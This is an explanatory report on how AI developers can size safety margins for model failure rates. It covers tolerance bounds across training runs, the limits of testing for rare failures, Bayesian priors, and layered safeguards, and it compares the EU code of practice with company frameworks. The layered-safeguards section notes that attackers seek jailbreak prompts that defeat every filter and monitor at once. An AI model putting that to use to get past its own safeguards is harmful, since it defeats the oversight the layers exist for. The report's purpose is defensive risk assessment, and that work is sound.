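A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between an estimated risk and the highest risk it will accept. The developer can use a forecast of spread to decide how large that gap should be. It sets a limit, estimates how bad an unlucky outcome could plausibly be, and goes ahead only if that outcome stays below the limit. With only a few training runs, the required margin can be larger than the limit. For extremely rare failures, no practical amount of testing is enough, so the case for safety has to include other evidence. The European Union's code of practice and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google leave the size of the margin to judgment rather than tying it to a measured spread.

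### Tolerance bounds

Suppose a developer has trained several models with the same recipe and measured how often each one gives a harmful answer to a set of test requests. The failure rates average 3%, with a between-run standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the developer's limit is 5%. If failure rates follow a bell curve and the mean and standard deviation are exact, 95% of runs will fall below 3 + 1.645 × 1 = 4.6%, so the recipe passes.

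In practice both figures are estimates, and an unlucky sample can make the spread look smaller than it is. A tolerance bound allows for this. If m is the average of n runs and s is their standard deviation, the bound is

m + ks,

where k is large enough that the bound lies above the true 95th percentile in 95% of experiments of this size. For a bell curve, k is t′/√n, where t′ is the 95% quantile of a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645√n. Its value is 7.66 for three runs and 2.91 for ten, and it approaches 1.645 as the number of runs grows.

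The table shows the tolerance bound for runs with the average and standard deviation in the example. The middle column shows a weaker bound, which covers only the next run.

| Training runs | 95% bound for the next run | Tolerance bound for 95% of future runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| 25 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Distribution known | 4.6% | 4.6% |

With three runs, the required margin ks is 7.7 points, which is more than the limit itself, so at this spread even a recipe with an average failure rate near zero would not pass. With ten runs, the average would have to be 2.1% or lower to pass. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, the developer would need nearly 70 runs to bring the tolerance bound down to 5%.

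The bound for the next run is a one-sided version of the textbook range that Blackwell and colleagues use. A new run exceeds it 5% of the time, averaged over chance variation in the earlier runs. Ten runs are enough to pass by this standard. The standard suits a developer who plans to train one more model, but a developer who wants to approve a recipe for repeated use needs the tolerance bound.

Both columns assume the failure rate follows a bell curve, which can't be exactly right because the rate can't fall below zero. If its logarithm follows a bell curve instead, with the rate's mean and standard deviation unchanged, the tolerance bound becomes 34% from three runs, 7.3% from ten and 4.9% when the distribution is known. The choice of curve affects the bound most when there are only a few runs, which provide too little data to check that choice.

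A developer who trains enough models doesn't have to choose a curve. The chance that n runs all fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95ⁿ, which drops under 5% at 59 runs. So if 59 runs all have failure rates below 5%, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs will too. Covering 99% of future runs with the same confidence takes 299 runs.

Even a good recipe can easily fail this rule. In the bell-curve example, each run has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit, so the chance that all 59 stay below it is 26%. For large models, 59 runs are also too expensive.

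### Why two clusters break the calculation

Suppose that 90% of runs have a failure rate of 2.67% and the other 10% have a rate of 6%. The average is still 3% and the standard deviation is still 1 point, so a bell curve puts the 95th percentile at 4.6%. The true 95th percentile is 6%, and one run in ten exceeds the limit.

An exact standard deviation doesn't prevent this error. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality limits the share of runs at or above μ + cσ to

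1/(1 + c²).

For a share of 5%, c is √19, or 4.36, so a developer who knows the mean and standard deviation but not the shape has to allow for a failure rate of 7.4%. The inequality's worst case is a distribution with exactly two values, which is why the normal calculation is so inaccurate for bimodal outcomes.

Small samples make the problem worse because they are more likely to miss the bad runs, and the bound is lowest when they do. In the example, ten runs have a 35% chance of all landing in the better cluster. If runs within that cluster differ by only 0.1 points, the developer will calculate a tolerance bound of about 3.0% and see a comfortable margin.

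When runs could plausibly fall into two clusters, the developer is better off forecasting the share of bad runs directly. Ten good runs in a row are compatible with a true share of bad runs of up to 26%. The standard deviation of those ten runs can't be used to lower that figure, but evidence from smaller models or an early warning sign during training might lower it.

### Before and after training

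Before training, the developer doesn't know which run it will get, so the margin has to cover the spread between runs. Once the model exists, the developer can test it directly. The spread is then only background information, and it matters less the more the tests can reveal.

Suppose the finished model fails on 4.2% of 1,000 separate requests. From this test alone, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.2%, which is over the limit. The developer could combine the result with the earlier forecast of 3%, give or take 1 point, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The estimate then falls to 3.9% and the upper bound to 4.7%, so the model passes. If the test used 10,000 requests and measured the same rate, the bound would be 4.5% with or without the forecast.

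For common failures, a longer test therefore soon makes the spread between runs irrelevant. It also shows which of the two clusters a model belongs to, because 1,000 requests usually distinguish a failure rate of 6% from one of 2.67%. A developer who tests every model and discards the bad ones loses the cost of a training run but doesn't release a dangerous model. For rare failures, the test is weaker, so the forecast still matters a lot and a wrong one can do more harm.

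After training, the relevant spread is the variation in the finished model's own behavior, especially its tail rate. A safety margin for that rate is more naturally a factor than a number of points. A developer can choose the factor from the record of earlier forecasts. With a record like Sheahan and Carroll's, where a factor of 11 covered 95% of the predictions, the developer could require the forecast to be at most one-eleventh of the limit. The factor would have to be much larger for failures by agents or for Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk.

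Testing after training protects the public only if the model can do no harm before the tests are finished. Developers now use new models internally before release and let them act in realistic environments during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. On that view, the spread of possible outcomes is a safety concern during training, as well as a financial one.

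### What a changed model requires

A test result applies only to the model tested. If the developer pretrains again with the same recipe, the average failure rate may stay similar, but different jailbreaks will succeed, as Chang and colleagues found. Retesting only the prompts that broke the old model would miss many of the new model's weak points.

The change in which prompts succeed also affects how large the new test has to be. Suppose the old model fails on 3% of requests, the new one fails on 4%, and the developer wants a 90% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. If d is the share of requests on which exactly one of the two models fails, the test needs about

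n = 8.6d/0.01²

requests. If the new model fails on all the old requests plus some others, d is 1% and about 850 requests are enough. If the two models fail on entirely different requests, d is 7% and the test needs about 6,000.

A smaller update, such as another round of post-training, may leave more of the old behavior in place, but the developer has to measure how much. Even when the weights stay the same, new tools or longer reasoning can change the failure rate.

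Another problem is that repeated retraining gives a developer more chances to pass the test with an unsafe model. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time, a developer who submits five unsafe models in turn has a 23% chance of getting at least one through. The developer needs a stricter test or a fresh set of requests for each attempt, and should count the models that failed.

### Why testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates

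Engineers met these limits decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems with a permitted failure probability of about one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or 10^−10 per hour. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years on average before the first failure, and 10,000 copies tested at once would run for 114 years.

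Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as engineers find and fix its faults. They concluded that these models still require impossibly long tests. As the common faults disappear, the remaining ones take longer and longer to show up, so the data run out well before the failure rate reaches the target.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone should believe about a program after it has run for a time T without failing. If that person starts with no view about the failure rate λ, treating all values as equally plausible, the chance that the program runs for a further time t without failing is

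∫ T e^(−λT) × e^(−λt) dλ = T/(T + t).

When t equals T, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 1% chance of surviving the next 99,000. By the same formula, a model that has given 1,000 harmless answers has about a 0.1% chance of giving another million without a harmful one.

Assuming that all failure rates are equally plausible is pessimistic, because it gives high rates a lot of weight. But the formula shows why a long record without failures supports only modest claims about a much longer future. It applies to any system that people judge by its record alone.

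A widely used AI model produces answers far faster than an aircraft accumulates flying hours, so its developer can measure fairly rare failures from real traffic. But that evidence arrives after release, and false alarms by the judge still hide the rarest failures. Developers also replace AI models more often than flight software, and each replacement weakens the claim that past operation predicts future behavior.

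OpenAI acknowledges part of this gap in its proposals for frontier training. It wants its documentation to become a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. It calls this an aspiration and says matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

### The reply from prior evidence

Engineers judge a new aircraft or AI model by its test results and by how earlier versions behaved, how its developers built it, and whether there is a reason to expect a particular failure. A Bayesian calculation can include this other evidence as a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes before the test.

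Littlewood and Strigini accepted this approach, but showed how much the prior has to contribute. One convenient prior has the same effect as B hours of earlier operation without failures, and changes the formula to

(B + T)/(B + T + t).

For an even chance of a billion further hours without a failure, B + T must be a billion. If the test lasts 10,000 hours, the prior has to supply 99.999% of that total, so anyone who accepts the conclusion must have been almost convinced of it before the test began.

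The same thing happens with AI models. Suppose a developer is initially 90% sure that a model gives a harmful answer at most once in a million requests, and assigns the other 10% to a worse failure rate, shown in the left column below. The model then gives 3,000 answers, none of them harmful.

| Failure rate if the model is worse | Remaining chance that it is worse |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
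| 1 in 10,000 | 7.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.8% |

The test nearly rules out a rate of one in 1,000 but hardly changes the chance that the rate is one in 100,000. For the rarer failure, the developer's confidence still comes almost entirely from the original 90%.

Earlier models can still provide good evidence for a prior. In OpenAI's tests, the previous model's failure rates predicted the new model's fairly well. A developer with a long series of similar models can measure how much failure rates usually change between releases and build the prior from that record.

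This works best when the new model resembles the old ones. A record of short conversations is weak evidence about an agent that works alone for days. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that experience with earlier software products and a sound development process both raise confidence in a new program, but neither comes close to establishing a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

### The reply from layered safeguards

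Another reply is that no single safeguard has to be extremely reliable. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 100 and a filter misses one harmful answer in 100, the user sees a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests. Three such layers could in principle lower the rate to one in a million, and four to one in 100 million, even though each layer fails often enough for testers to measure its failure rate in an afternoon.

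Developers already layer their safeguards. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describe four layers. Access controls adjust the safeguards to the kind of user, and classifiers check requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring examines the answers in more detail, and a response team patches discovered jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar defense in depth, from isolated test environments during research to monitoring after release.

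Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. If two layers have failure rates a and b, and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

If two layers each fail 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures raises the rate at which both fail from one in 10,000 to about one in 900. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to one in 200. Attackers push the correlation up by looking for prompts that defeat every layer at once. Layers trained on the same known jailbreaks may also miss the same attacks.

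Butler and Finelli raised this objection to a method that was popular in aviation, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. They pointed to experiments in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. They also argued that nobody can confirm independence at extremely low failure rates, because doing so would require observing joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

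A tester can avoid assuming independence by testing the second layer only on answers that got past the first. The joint failure rate is then

P(first layer fails) × P(second layer fails | first layer fails).

Testing the second layer on answers that get past the first doesn't by itself reduce the number of requests needed. If one answer in 1,000 gets past the first layer, collecting 300 such answers takes 300,000 requests. A second layer that stops all 300 has a miss rate below 1%, which gives a joint rate below one in 100,000. The ordinary 3/n bound for 300,000 requests without a failure is the same.

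This approach saves work when the tester can easily produce first-layer failures, for instance from a version of the model without refusal training. If the second layer stops all 3,000 such answers, the bound on the rate at which both layers fail drops to one in a million. But these answers have to resemble the harmful answers that the released model would give, as importance sampling also requires.

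Layers make low failure rates easier to reach and somewhat easier to measure, but the margin has to allow for failures the layers share. A developer could estimate the correlation between the layers' failures from attacks on the whole system, then use the upper end of that estimate to set the margin.

### Margins in the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and an optional code of practice gives them one way to meet those duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

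The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers who sign it must define measurable levels of risk, decide whether a model's risk is acceptable and include a safety margin in that decision. The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" relating to the sources of the risk, the quality of the assessment and the chance that safeguards fail.

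This definition contains no number or formula, but one of its examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is close to the method of choosing a factor from past forecast errors. A developer could meet the requirement with such a calculation. A qualitative argument could also be enough, because the *Code of Practice for GPAI* allows risk estimates such as "moderate" or "critical" in place of probabilities.

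Developers must give the EU's AI Office a report with "details of the safety margins incorporated" before they put a model on the market. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. These reports could eventually show how companies set their margins, but the published versions may be summaries.

The guidance on testing covers only some sources of spread. Its examples of good practice include using large enough samples and repeating evaluations under different conditions, such as with changed prompts. These methods can measure variation from sampling and wording, but the chapter gives no example of retraining a model with another seed. A developer can therefore follow the guidance without learning anything about the spread between training runs.

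### Margins in company frameworks

An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer between the models the company tested and the point where a dangerous capability might appear. Such a buffer would allow for growth between rounds of tests, but the factor was fixed rather than calculated from measured variation.

Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". On its policy page, the company also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that quantitative predictions might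 become necessary.

The current policy, version 3.4 from July 2026, sets no numerical margin. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic does use numbers to define one capability threshold, the one for automated AI research. Among other conditions, progress must run at double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. Comparing current progress with the fastest past period allows for some natural variation, but it defines the threshold for acting rather than a margin around it.

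OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026) refers to "appropriate safety margins". For example, if OpenAI is "unable to rule out" that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because better prompting or tools may reveal more capability.

This rule can work like a tolerance bound, since in both cases greater uncertainty leads to more caution. But a tolerance bound specifies how much evidence is enough, whereas OpenAI makes a holistic judgment. The framework quantifies severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but a developer must also choose an acceptable probability of that harm to calculate a margin.

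OpenAI applied the rule in August 2026 to Astra, a model then in development. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities under its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is still the basis for its decisions about the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, after more tests, the company believed by September that Astra met the threshold.

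In this case the cautious assumption proved correct and gave OpenAI several weeks to prepare. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new precautionary monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses a "safety buffer" to allow for progress between assessments. It sets alert thresholds that should give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If models improve faster than expected, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. It may also move a threshold after a model reaches it, if the model still seems far from the critical level. The framework does not specify the buffer's size, and Google accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

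A forecast of spread would fit into this design. Suppose models' gains on some capability scale between assessments follow a bell curve, with an average of 7 points and a standard deviation of 3 points. An alert threshold 7 points below the critical level would give too little warning half of the time. A buffer of 7 + 1.645 × 3, or about 12 points, would reduce that chance to 5%.

The rules for changed models raise a separate problem, since they determine when a developer has to repeat its assessment.

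| Framework | When a changed model needs a new assessment |
|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Before release of a deliberate change that seriously weakens the safety justification, such as a material change in capabilities, tendencies or tools |
| Anthropic | When it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed; other released models wait for a report every three to six months |
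| Google | When new capabilities or better performance could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable |

A retrained model may have the same capabilities as its predecessor but refuse different requests. That difference alone would not trigger a new analysis of the individual model under the Anthropic and Google rules, because both depend on increased capability. The EU code covers changes in a model's tendencies, but the developer has to notice them first. The code also allows lighter treatment of a model that scores no higher than a safe reference model on simple benchmarks and has no known differences that would increase the risk. Under the code, that comparison should include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error. Two models trained with the same recipe could easily pass the benchmark comparison but be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, so the developer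 would have to repeat the jailbreak tests to find out.
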